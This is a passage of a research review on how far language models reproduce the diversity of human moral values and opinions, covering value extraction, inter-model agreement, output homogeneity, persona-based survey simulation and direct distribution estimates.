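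Applied to all the human and model reasons, Kaleido produced 3,783 different expressions, some as specific as "emotional well-being of your brother". Russo and colleagues grouped them in three steps:

- An OpenAI model converted each expression into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and a clustering program sorted similar expressions into 73 groups. The groups overlapped heavily, scoring 0.09 on a scale where 1 means clear separation and 0 means overlap.
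- GPT-4o-mini named the groups, removed duplicates and moved expressions that seemed out of place.
- Five research assistants revised the result, and four of them arrived at the same 60 values.

This process could bias the comparison. Three annotators unanimously approved 91% of Kaleido's training examples, but they judged whether a value was relevant to a situation, not whether a writer had appealed to it. A model may write "autonomy" where a person writes "it's your money". If Kaleido's guesses vary more on informal writing, the count exaggerates the diversity of people's values. If it returns the same standard values for almost any text, the count understates the diversity of both people's and models' values. Russo and colleagues don't report Kaleido's accuracy separately for human and model writing.

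The grouping could also introduce errors. The final list separates care from nurturing and welfare from well-being, so different words for similar values can be counted as different values. As printed, the list has 59 names and omits honesty, although honesty is in both top tens.

The length of the explanations could also matter. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) notes that longer explanations can contain more moral words, which affects simple counts, but its own results held up under a method less sensitive to length. Russo and colleagues' figures suggest that the models' explanations mentioned values many more times than people's did. Values outside the models' top ten made up about 65% of people's mentions and 18% of the models', a ratio of 3.5. But in a separate list of the values that models neglected most, the largest difference is 41%, for inclusivity. These results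 are compatible only if the list compares raw counts and the models' explanations contained at least 2.5 times as many mentions. More mentions would normally include more of the rarer values, so length is unlikely to explain why the models' values were so concentrated.

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) avoided the extraction problem by having people and models choose from the same list of ten moral principles. On everyday wrongs, the three most advanced models' choices overlapped more with each other than the annotators' choices did. But the models didn't rely more heavily on a single principle. Avoiding harm was the most common choice in both groups, and it made up 41.3% of the annotators' choices and 34.7% of the models'.

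In another part of the test, the models and annotators classified what was wrong with excuses for not doing something. The models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time, while the annotators' most common choice, "irrelevant", accounted for 37.9%. The study had five annotators, all from a similar Central European background, so its results are weak evidence about the range of reasons in a larger population.

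What researchers ask for may also narrow the range of reasons that models give. Russo and colleagues asked for a verdict and a "concise explanation". In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) instead asked models to list the points that a good analysis of a dilemma should cover. On 100 dilemmas, the lists from three leading models covered 83.6–89.0% of the points that philosophers had listed. The same models' ordinary written analyses scored only 68.2–71.9% against those points. The models could evidently produce many considerations that they left out of their ordinary answers. The lists don't show whether the models would give different reasons if asked the same question repeatedly.

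### Giving the model sampled values

Russo and colleagues tried to widen the range of answers with a method they call Dynamic Moral Profiling, which gives the model a different set of values before each answer. They first calculated how often each of the 60 values appeared in the human reasons. They then modeled the mix of values for each topic with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating sets of shares that add up to 1. If a value's overall share is g, its share within a topic has mean g and variance

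g(1 − g) / (α + 1)

where a larger α keeps the topics closer to the overall mix. Autonomy's overall share among people was 5.5%. With α = 10, the setting they chose, its share within a topic has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, compared with 3 points if α = 50.

For each run, the method draws a profile, such as three values with weights that add up to 1, from the topic's mix and tells the model to judge the dilemma by that profile. The profiles don't reveal how people judged the dilemma.

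The average gap fell from the panel's 22 percentage points to 8, which Russo and colleagues report as a 64.3% improvement. In the most divided dilemmas, it fell from 31 points to 5. The ten most common values made up 51.3% of the models' mentions, down from 81.6%, and the entropy of the values rose from 0.46 to 0.52.

Random variety alone wouldn't produce this result. A model that always split evenly would match people on the most divided dilemmas, but its overall gap would be about 25 points. Profiles built the same way from the broad categories of moral foundations theory brought no improvement.

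The 64.3% improvement is probably too optimistic, because it depends on the choice of α and the researchers compared values of α on the same dilemmas. The gap was 8.0 points with α = 10, 13.7 with α = 5 and 11.6 with α = 20. On the 300 additional dilemmas, the gap fell from 24 points to 11, an improvement of 54.2%.

The 5-point gap on the most divided dilemmas is also surprisingly small. With 32 runs per dilemma, even a model whose underlying probabilities exactly matched the human split would miss it by about 7 points on average, just by chance. Averaging several rounds of sampling before the comparison could explain the lower figure.

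Someone who asks a model for advice usually sees only one answer, so varying the answers between runs doesn't expose that person to other views. Russo and colleagues therefore tested a version that combines several profiles into one explanation. They showed 100 people five dilemmas each, with both an ordinary and a combined explanation for every dilemma. Participants preferred the combined explanation in 51.6% of comparisons. The paper reports this as statistically significant, but it amounts to about 258 choices against 242, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The combined explanation had a clearer advantage in how well it reflected several reasonable perspectives, which participants rated at 4.46 out of 7, compared with 4.11 for the ordinary one.

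## Agreement between different models

One model's answers usually vary little, so a researcher might try to recover human disagreement by pooling answers from different companies' models. The mixed panel that judged the Moral Dilemma Dataset matched people slightly better than any single model did. But pooling helps only to the extent that the models differ, and published studies conflict on how much they do.

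### What counts as reasonable

Patel and colleagues tested 26 models on 25 questions about what is legally reasonable. The law often requires reasonable behavior without giving a figure, such as a time limit for a grocery store to clean up a spill. The models came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, DeepSeek and xAI, and each answered every question 20 times with a number and no explanation. The researchers also recruited 500 people online and asked about half of them for the reasonable quantity and the rest for the ideal one. The comparison with the models uses only the first group, roughly 250 people.

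They compared the spreads with the Brown–Forsythe test, which checks whether answers' average distance from their group's median is the same in both groups. The difference was significant on 20 of the 25 questions, after a correction for running many tests. The test detects a difference in either direction, so the median absolute deviations are needed to tell which group varied more. The paper lists these deviations for 22 questions, and the models' was smaller than people's on 13, larger on five and equal on four.

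| Question | People's median absolute deviation | Models' median absolute deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a permit for a demonstration | $75 | $0 |
| Share of profits a carmaker spends on extra safety features | 5 points | 2 points |
| Length of a traffic stop | 3 minutes | 0 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Hourly attorney's fee for a charity | $40 | $50 |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 8 days | 60 days |
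| Error in a used car's odometer reading | 100 miles | 2,000 miles |

Asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat, nearly every model answered 24 hours. A pooled spread close to zero is easier to interpret than a large one, because the variance within models and the variance between them must both be small. Repeating the question or switching to another company's model would have produced little disagreement. On six of the 25 questions, including the one about landlords, at least half of the pooled answers were the same number. Patel and colleagues conclude that models sometimes treat a flexible legal standard as if it were a fixed rule.

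The reversed result for immigrant detention is partly due to scale. The median answer was 10 days for people and 90 days for models, and larger numbers usually come with larger deviations. Relative to the median, the deviation was 0.8 for people and 0.67 for models, so the models varied slightly less in proportion. Pooling the models' answers produced plenty of variety on this question, but it differed from the variety among people, since a randomly chosen model answer gave a longer time than a randomly chosen person's answer about 94% of the time.

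### Verdicts and stated principles

Machidon and colleagues compared how much models agreed with each other and how much people did on the same cases. They selected 500 short cases from the existing ETHICS collection, 100 from each of five areas, including everyday wrongs, excuses for neglecting a duty, and claims about what someone deserves. Three people from a pool of five judged each case, as did three leading models of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2. For each case, they chose between two options.

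Pairs of models gave the same verdict 91.2% of the time, compared with 88.1% for pairs of annotators. With three judges and two options, the verdicts on a case are either unanimous or split two to one, and in a split only one of the three pairs agrees. The models therefore split on about 66 of the 500 cases, and the annotators on about 89. This difference is small and might have disappeared with another five annotators.

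The difference was larger in the reasons judges gave for calling an everyday action wrong, which they chose from the list of ten principles. Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two judges as the number of principles both cited, divided by the number at least one cited. If one judge cites harm and honesty and another cites harm and respect, the overlap is one third. The average overlap was 0.687 between two models, 0.420 between two annotators, and 0.350 between a model and an annotator.

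The gap in reasons varied by type of case. On the cases about what someone deserves, judges had to pick a single reason, and two models picked the same one 76.0% of the time, compared with 72.7% for two annotators. The study's four smaller open models picked the same reason only 57.3% of the time on these cases, even though all four are from Google's Gemma family or based on it.

### Studies that found more disagreement

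An earlier experiment with forum dilemmas found little agreement between models. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, gave seven models 10,826 posts from r/AmItheAsshole. They chose posts from late 2022 and early 2023 because, as far as they could tell, the models had not seen them in training. Each model chose one of the forum's five verdicts: the poster is to blame, the other party is, both are, neither is, or more information is needed. Six models judged each post three times, and GPT-4 judged each post twice.

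Across repeated runs of the same model, Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.37 for Llama 2 7B to 0.89 for Claude Haiku. Between different models, it never exceeded 0.33 and was often negative, meaning that the two models agreed less than expected by chance.

The values are negative mainly because some models used the verdicts very differently. Llama 2 blamed the person who posted in 79.2% of cases, while the forum did so in 17%. Mistral 7B blamed both parties, blamed neither or asked for more information in 86.2% of cases. If one model nearly always blames the poster and another hardly ever does, they disagree about almost every post, even if they would rank the posters' behavior similarly. Users would see different verdicts, but the disagreement reflects the models' general tendencies more than different judgments of particular cases.

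When more of the seven models chose a verdict, a larger share of the forum's commenters had usually chosen it too, at least for the two most common verdicts. A varied panel of models can therefore help identify which cases people find clear, even when the models agree poorly with each other.

Larger sets of models also differ in how firmly they favor one answer. In *Dropouts in Confidence*, Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2026) tested 32 open models on dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. They measured confidence as (2p − 1)², where p is the probability of the model's preferred choice. A model that splits 50/50 scores 0, and one that splits 98/2 scores 0.92. This measure equals one minus four times the variance, so a less confident model would give more varied answers when sampled repeatedly.

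Confidence varied more from model to model than from one type of dilemma to another. Most Gemma models were very confident, while most Llama models were much less confident. People's preferences depended more on the type of dilemma. For example, people strongly favored saving more lives but were close to indifferent between staying on course and swerving. Most models were about equally confident in both cases.

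Two models can differ in confidence and still prefer the same option, so this result doesn't show that their verdicts differ. Kwon and colleagues also measured each model's preferences, which are better evidence. They estimated how much nine features, such as being young or obeying the law, affected a character's chance of survival, and calculated the distance between each model's nine values and people's. The distance was 0.69 for Llama 3 70B and 1.92 for Qwen3-4B. The two models must therefore be at least 1.23 apart (1.92 minus 0.69), so they differed more from each other than Llama 3 70B did from people.

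Part of that range comes from including very small models, but large ones differ too. Gemma 3 27B was 1.31 from people, so it was at least 0.62 from Llama 3 70B. The models therefore disagree substantially about whom to save, although some disagree with people even more than with each other.

### Easy cases, hard cases and chance

The choice of cases can explain some of the conflict. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave 100 scenarios to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Each model answered in an instant mode and in a thinking mode, which lets it write out reasoning first. Agreement between the models, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.78 in instant mode and 0.79 in thinking mode.

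All five models gave the same instant verdict on 79 scenarios. On the other 21, agreement was low (alpha = 0.08). Those 21 included pushing someone off a footbridge to stop a trolley, torturing a suspect to find a bomb, harmless violations of taboos, and autonomous weapons. Measured agreement therefore depends on which scenarios a test includes, and a test made up mainly of familiar, easy ones would show near-unanimity.

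The figure of 0.08 exaggerates the contrast, because Madur defined the disputed scenarios as those on which at least one model dissented. When four of the five models agree, six of the ten pairs of models match, and when they split three to two, four pairs match. The average number of matching pairs could not have exceeded six. It was 5.4, which implies that a single model dissented on about 15 of the 21 scenarios.

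In thinking mode, the average on the same 21 scenarios rose to 6.7 matching pairs. Some of that rise could have happened without any reasoning, because the scenarios had been selected for disagreement in the other mode. The rise also isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study. Four scenarios that had been unanimous each had one dissenting answer in thinking mode. The study had no human answers for comparison, so it's unclear whether people would have split more evenly on the disputed scenarios, although many of them are standard examples of moral controversy.

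Chance correction explains another part of the conflict. In the forum experiment, Claude Haiku and PaLM 2 Bison had an alpha of only 0.33, which implies that they gave the same verdict on about 85% of posts. The alpha is low because each model cleared the person who posted in nearly 90% of cases, so they would agree on about 77% of posts by chance.

| Judges | Cases | Same verdict | Chance-corrected agreement |
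|---|---|---|---|
| Three leading models in Machidon and colleagues | 500 short cases, two options | 91% | 0.82 |
| Human annotators in the same study | 500 short cases, two options | 88% | 0.76 |
| Five models in Madur, instant mode | 100 scenarios, two options | about 90% | 0.78 |
| Claude Haiku and PaLM 2 Bison in Sachdeva and van Nuenen | 10,826 forum posts, five options | about 85% | 0.33 |

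The percentages in the last two rows are calculated from the published results. Raw agreement varies much less across the four rows than the coefficients do. In the forum experiment, however, this holds only for the most similar pair. Llama 2 and Mistral disagreed with the other models by any measure.

Those two were small models from 2023, so a model's generation may matter too. Newer and larger models may agree more because their developers have settled on similar methods. But age and size can't fully explain the difference, since the four larger models in the forum experiment still had alphas of only 0.13 to 0.33 with one another. The newer studies also used shorter cases and offered two verdicts instead of five. A fair test of whether models have converged would use the same posts and the same options for old and new models.

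How often two models should agree by chance depends on the assumptions used to calculate it. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) studies this problem with exam questions, where answers are right or wrong. Suppose two models each answer 80% of the questions correctly. If the calculation considers only their accuracy, they should agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the questions. Now suppose that 60% of the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and that each independently gets half of the others right. Both are still 80% accurate, but they agree on 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% of the questions. The extra 12 points come entirely from the mix of easy and hard questions.

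When Jo and colleagues allowed for question difficulty in two large sets of exam results, most of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. However, they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question looks hard if every model in the sample shares the same mistaken belief. They found almost no excess agreement when they analyzed only OpenAI's models, and it appeared only as they added models from other companies. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of the questions can explain away any pattern of agreement.

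The same ambiguity affects moral questions. If five models all condemn an action, the case may be clear or the models may share a bias. Human answers can help show which, because a case on which people also agree is probably clear. This is a reason to have people judge the same cases, as Machidon and colleagues did, rather than report only an agreement coefficient for the models. But the result then depends on which people take part.

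### Open-ended text

Models have far more room to differ when they write freely than when they choose a verdict. *Artificial Hivemind* covers more than 70 models and 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a product description, with 50 responses from each model to each request. Software scored how similar pairs of responses were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum, and the average score between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto word for word. When 25 models wrote a metaphor about time, their responses appeared to form two groups, one about a river and one about a weaver.

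These scores are higher than the paper's reference point of 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired responses. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that such pairs usually answer different requests. Any two sensible responses to the same request share a topic and some vocabulary, whoever writes them. A better baseline is a pair of responses that answer the same request with different ideas, such as one that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief.

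The baseline similarity between different ideas comes from responses by 43 of the original models. A clustering program identified which responses contained different ideas in one version of the measurement, and Claude Fable 5 did so in another. Pairs with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of them scored above 0.8, the threshold for strong repetition. A high score is therefore weak evidence that two responses make the same point.

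Part of the effect remains under the stricter baseline. In one of the original tests, 61.2% of pairs scored above 0.8, two to three times the rate for different ideas. But those pairs came from repeated responses by the same model, so they are better evidence of repetition within models than of agreement between them. The lowest average similarity between different models, 0.71, is about what different ideas would produce.

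Schaeffer and colleagues also read the time metaphors for content instead of relying on similarity scores. Of the original models' responses, 90.2% used a river metaphor and 3.3% used weaving. The responses had one dominant idea and many rare alternatives, rather than the two groups previously described, but they were still highly concentrated.

People's answers might be just as concentrated, since the river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time. The researchers tried to collect human responses for comparison but didn't use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

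### One-word answers

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for single words and counted exact matches instead of using similarity scores. Each model answered each of 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", eight times at a requested temperature of 1. In 28 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of all responses. Oak accounted for 95% of the trees and hammer for 95% of the tools. When asked simply to pick a word, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time.

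Human data were available for 20 of the categories, from a study in which American students listed as many examples as they could. Parikh used the first example each student gave. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' responses, compared with 36% of the students'. Only 31% of students named oak as their first tree. Countries were one of the two exceptions, because 66% of the students named the United States, while the models spread their answers across Japan, France, Canada and others.

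Those figures combine repeated answers from the same model with differences between models. Parikh therefore also gave each model one vote, for its most frequent answer, in the 14 categories with full human data. This is the closest equivalent to a survey with one answer per person. The top answer received 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the students'. The effective number of answers (the number of equally common answers that would be just as diverse) was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the students.

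The comparison isn't exact, since listing many examples is a different task from naming one, and the students answered around 2004. But the gap is large, and a broader sample of people would probably have given even more varied answers. Adding more models does little to close the gap, because models that don't give the most common answer usually give the same alternative. For instance, 91% of the condiment answers other than ketchup were mustard.

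Naming a tree is not a moral judgment, which limits what the census can show about ethics. The advantage of the task is that no answer is better than another, so the models converge even where they could differ without giving a worse answer.

### Explanations for the agreement

One possible cause is shared training text. Patel and colleagues point out that many developers draw on the same large collections of web pages, such as Common Crawl. If this were the main cause, base models from different developers should favor the same answers before post-training. The census offers some support. Parikh gave several open base models short lists of the most common answers and checked which answer each model assigned the highest probability. The base models ranked the panel's favorite first in 56–68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance. Word frequency alone does not explain the favorites,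 since the panel's top answer was the answer most frequent in ordinary text in only 14 of the 96 categories.

Similar post-training may also explain the agreement. If so, models should become more alike after the base stage, and those with unusual post-training should remain different. The most conventional answers in the census came from heavily trained assistants, and models tuned to play characters were among the least conventional. Two versions of DeepSeek's V3 share a base model, yet their most common answers differed in 40 of the 96 categories. Shared text can't explain that difference, so later training must be able to make models less alike as well as more alike.

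*Artificial Hivemind* mentions that models may also be similar because they learn from each other's output. A model trained on another's responses should reproduce the other model's rare answers and odd phrases as well as its popular answers. In the census, models from the same family shared particular rare answers more often than their general habits predicted. This is evidence of common ancestry within families, but it doesn't show that rival companies' models are trained on one another's output. A direct test would be to train two copies of a base model on data that differs only in whether it includes another model's responses.

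The most favorable explanation is that models agree because they recognize better answers. Some moral questions may have answers that careful people would accept after reflection, and a capable model might reach them more reliably than a typical survey participant. If so, models should agree most on questions where informed people also converge after discussion, and they should still agree on unfamiliar cases. Madur warns that models may instead have memorized the standard answers to textbook dilemmas. Testing them on new dilemmas with the same moral structure but different details would help show whether they are recalling answers or judging the cases.

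If models agree because they find better answers, they should agree more when they think for longer, but the evidence on this is weak so far. The thinking modes in Madur's study left overall agreement almost unchanged, but some of them did very little thinking. Claude used an average of 33 tokens per answer, and Qwen 2,639. A rise in agreement would also be hard to interpret, because reasoning can make answers more conventional even when no answer is more correct than another. Of the 25 models in the census whose reasoning could be switched off, 22 gave more conventional answers with it on, such as "oak" when asked to name a tree.

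Finally, some agreement may come from the form of the question. Huang found that models often lean towards one word or option regardless of the dilemma. If several models share a preference for "no", they will agree whenever "no" is an option, even if they judge the case differently. Reversing the question would reveal this, because models that share only a preference for the word should still answer "no", contradicting their earlier verdicts.

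## Simulating a population: personas and direct estimates

Pooling answers from different models reproduces little of the disagreement among people when the models favor the same answers. To simulate a whole population's answers, researchers more often give one model different personas and call the resulting set of answers a silicon sample.

Emulation pools the answers of many simulated respondents. Researchers often copy each respondent's description, or persona, from a real survey participant, such as a 47-year-old woman with a college degree, a middle income and Republican leanings. They might use a hundred personas, with ages, incomes and parties in about the same proportions as in the population. The model answers the question once as each persona, and the combined answers give a share for each option.

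Simulating a population with personas works only if each answer behaves like a random draw from the answers of people who fit the persona. If 70% of them would say yes, the model should answer yes about 70% of the time. The pooled answers would then include both the differences between kinds of people and the disagreement among people of the same kind.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, trace persona-based simulation to Argyle and colleagues (2023), who reported in *Out of One, Many* that demographic personas could reproduce aggregate patterns in US political surveys. According to Suchecki and Florès's summary, Bisbee and colleagues (2024) found that simulated answers varied too little and depended on the wording and timing of the prompts. The lack of variation has persisted in models newer than those in either paper.

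### Describing a split without producing it

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested the assumption behind emulation with a task that didn't involve opinions. They told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and requested one answer per call. At temperature 1, it answered A in all 200 calls. After they swapped the percentages, it answered B in all 200. When they instead asked for the distribution in a single call, GPT-4o correctly described a 70/30 split.

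Raising the temperature would not fix the lack of variety in these answers, because GPT-4o's odds in favor of A were about 2.5 million to one. At temperature 2, the highest setting available, they would still be about 1,600 to one, and a 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17. Asking for a split increased the odds of A, which were only about 670 to one without the instruction about percentages.

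Jang and colleagues also had GPT-4o write down a random number between 0 and 1, then answer A if it was below 0.7 and B otherwise. The model applied the rule correctly in all 200 runs but always answered A, because every number it wrote was between 0.23 and 0.65. Truly random numbers would have led to B about 60 times. When the model was asked for 20 answers in one call, the proportions were nearly right. But the answers came in almost the same order in separate calls, which suggests that the model composed a list to fit the percentages instead of making 20 random choices.

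Opinion questions showed the same pattern. The researchers asked GPT-4o 100 questions with five-point scales from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans, each under 100 personas that specified race, sex, age, education, income and party. For 20 of the questions, they also repeated each question 50 times with each of five personas. Of these 100 pairs of persona and question, 57 produced one answer in all 50 calls, and 80 produced the same answer in more than 90% of calls. Each persona's six details fit many thousands of people who disagree with one another, so this consistency is more realistic for one person with firm opinions than for the whole group.

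Pooled over the personas, GPT-4o's answers had an average total variation distance of 0.46 from the Pew results. Asking for the percentages in a single request, without personas, reduced the distance to 0.22. Matching the personas to the people who had answered each question gave a distance of 0.48, so badly chosen personas did not cause the larger error. Direct estimation was also better on the 25 questions where GPT-4o's estimates were worst, with a distance of 0.34, compared with 0.49 for the personas.

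Jang and colleagues repeated the artificial tests, but not the Pew questions, on five other models. With a 70/30 target, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer in every call, and Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 did so in 99% of calls. GPT-5.4 came close to the target, giving its most common answer in 77% of calls, so at least one newer model has less trouble producing a split. But it did worse with more options, and its answers had a distance of 0.50 from a target that put 40% on each end of a five-point scale. All five models could list answers in the right proportions, with a distance of at most 0.05 on every target.

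Some projects need a separate answer from each persona, for example to simulate conversations. For such projects, the researchers varied three things between calls: the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt. This reduced the distance between GPT-4o's answers and the Pew results from 0.46 to 0.36.

Some of the variation that came from rewording questions resembled human disagreement, although such variation need not. The difference between Democratic and Republican personas matched the direction of the real difference on 76% of the 25 questions that allowed a comparison, up from 64%. That is an improvement of only three questions.

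### Base models and post-trained models

Grief-Albert and colleagues think that studies of simulated opinion conflict partly because they mix up emulation and estimation. Most of the discouraging results come from post-trained models, which may be good at one task and bad at the other. To separate the tasks, the researchers compared three base models with their post-trained versions. They used 59 four-option questions about the economy from a 2019 Pew survey, and simulated the general public and six groups: Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, high-income people, and Protestants.

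For emulation, each model answered every question 100 times per group in its own words, without seeing the options. Another language model then assigned each reply to an option. The base models continued an interview transcript in which the participant had just mentioned an attribute, such as being a Democrat, while the post-trained models were instructed to answer as someone with that attribute. For estimation, both kinds of model gave a percentage for each option. The table shows the average total variation distance from the human answers.

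| Model | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The base models were better at emulation in all three pairs and for every group. The post-trained models were better at estimation in two pairs, while the two small Olmo models were nearly equal. Jang and colleagues likewise found that base models came closer to a requested split than their post-trained versions did.

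An even split across the four options, which requires no knowledge of opinion, would have had an average total variation distance of 0.271 from the human answers. The post-trained models' emulations were much worse than the even split, and the base models' were only slightly better than it. But total variation distance ignores how far apart the options are on an ordered scale. The researchers also calculated the Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of steps along the scale that answers would have to move to match the human distribution. It was 0.42 to 0.46 steps for the base models and 0.58 for the even split. The base models had therefore put many of their misplaced answers next to the right option.

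Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger post-trained model that the researchers tested only on estimation, was the most accurate, with a distance of 0.142. Anyone who needs only the percentages would do better to ask a strong assistant than to pool a base model's replies. The case for base models applies to tasks that need individual replies, where the post-trained models were very repetitive. Even at temperature 1.5, the post-trained models' replies to a question had 8 to 14 times as much word-pair overlap as the base models' replies.

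Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model plays an assistant who in turn plays a Democrat or a Protestant, so the same character shapes every reply. They acknowledge a simpler possibility, that post-training makes all output less varied. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and the difference in prompts might also contribute.

Sorting the replies introduced some error. The model that assigned replies to options agreed with a human annotator on 74% of a test sample, and it rejected 13% to 21% of the base models' replies as unusable. The leading companies don't release their base models, so outside researchers can't check whether base models' advantage in emulation holds for the strongest systems.

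### Differences within and between groups

A persona can erase the disagreement within a group and exaggerate the difference between groups. Suppose a model answers a yes/no question for two groups by giving every member the answer that most of their group would give. Each group then appears unanimous, and if the two majorities differ, the groups appear completely opposed.

| Who answers | Group 1, yes | Group 2, yes | Variance within groups | Variance between groups |
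|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, majorities on opposite sides | 60% | 40% | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Model simulating them | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.25 |
| People, majorities on the same side | 80% | 60% | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Model simulating them | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

When the majorities are on opposite sides, a 20-point difference between the groups becomes a 100-point difference. The total variance is still 0.25, the same as for the people, so checking the overall spread would not reveal the problem. When both majorities say yes, the same pattern removes the difference between the groups. Critics who say models flatten groups and critics who say models stereotype them can therefore both be right.

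Grief-Albert and colleagues compared their six groups in pairs to measure how much the groups differed. The average distance between two simulated groups was about 0.7 times the human distance for the base models and about twice the human distance for the post-trained ones. The base models also ranked the pairs by distance more accurately, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.75, compared with 0.35 to 0.59 for the post-trained models.

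The base models' underlying differences between groups were probably slightly smaller than 0.7 times the human ones, because chance inflates the measured distances. With about 80 usable replies per group and question, chance alone can produce a distance of about 0.1 between two groups with identical opinions.

Chen and colleagues found exaggeration in newer models and on a wider range of subjects. They used ten questions from the General Social Survey of Americans, including the death penalty, abortion and the legalization of marijuana, and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models. For the questions whose answers have a natural order, they calculated what share of the variance lay between groups. In the first pair of rows above, that share is 4% for the people and 100% for the model. This measure leaves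 out questions whose answers have no natural order, such as those on the death penalty and abortion, but both Claude models also exaggerated on a second measure that covers every question.

Political views explained about 10% of the variance in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variance in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, they explained 1.5% among Americans and up to 67% in the models' answers. When real people were asked whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, the share of answers on the high side of the scale differed by less than 5 points between education levels. In Sonnet 4.6's simulation, it differed by 74 points. Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated more than Haiku 4.5, even though it is the more capable model.

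Asking for probabilities instead of one answer did not help either. On the US questions with ordered options, the share of variance between groups was typically 8 percentage points too high when Sonnet 4.6 gave single answers, and 10 points too high when it gave a probability for each option for each persona. Direct estimation can therefore be accurate for a whole population and still misrepresent the groups within it.

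Longer personas do not solve this either. Suchecki and Florès built 14,000 personas, each from 31 details about a real participant in the European Social Survey, including the participant's answers to 21 questions about personal values. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer 15 other survey questions as those people. They then used the 31 details to predict both the real people's answers and the models' answers, and expressed all the results as shares of the variance in the real people's answers.

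| Who answers | Variance the persona explains | Variance left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real people | 0.192 | 0.808 | 1.000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.255 | 0.872 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.468 | 0.147 | 0.615 |

Gemini's answers varied 87% as much as people's, but most of their variance came from differences between personas, while most of the human variance came from differences that the personas did not capture. Gemini also ran at temperature 0, where repeated answers barely change. Its 0.255 is therefore mostly the prediction method's error in estimating a nearly fixed response, not disagreement among people who share a persona.

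Some of the variance in people's answers that the personas don't explain is noise. If noise made up about 39% of the total variance, as it did in the survey that Ahn and colleagues analyzed, the personas would explain about 31% of the stable variance in people's answers. That is still far less than the 70% to 73% of the variance that they explained in each model's answers.

The models also relied on only a few of the 31 details, usually those closest in meaning to the question. When Suchecki and Florès removed the most influential detail, the second most influential one took its place for GPT-5-mini on 13 of the 15 questions. Adding details to a persona may therefore give the model more ways to predict a typical answer without making the model more like a particular person.

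### Asking for the spread of moral judgments

If models can describe a distribution of answers better than they can produce one, researchers can ask them directly how much people disagree. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, tried this with 144 short moral scenarios. They recruited 727 Americans, representative in age, gender and ethnicity, to rate the scenarios from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral). Half the scenarios came from earlier studies. The researchers wrote the other half by changing morally important features, such as the harm done or the intention behind it, so that models were unlikely to have seen them in training.

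GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 and Qwen3 32B judged the scenarios. As a baseline, each model rated every scenario 500 times. The researchers then asked the models to estimate the share of people who would choose each of the nine ratings. Separately, they asked for the mean and standard deviation of people's ratings, and turned these into a full distribution by fitting a bell curve and cutting it off at the ends of the scale. They also asked for more details of the distribution's shape, and tried averaging the first two estimates. The table gives the total variation distance from people's ratings.

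| Method | GPT-5 | Average of four models |
|---|---|---|
| 500 repeated ratings | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Share for each rating | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| More details of the shape | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Average of shares and bell curve | 0.27 | 0.33 |

Asking GPT-5 for the shares halved its distance from the human ratings, but about 27% of the answers would still have to move to a different rating to match people's. The weaker models did better when asked for the two summary numbers than for nine separate shares, and Qwen3 32B returned usable shares for only 81 of the 144 scenarios.

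A bell curve fits divided opinion poorly. If half of a group rates an action −3 and half rates it 3, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 3. The fitted curve would put many people near 0, though nobody gave that rating. Asking the models about extra peaks should fix this in principle, but their more detailed estimates were less accurate overall.

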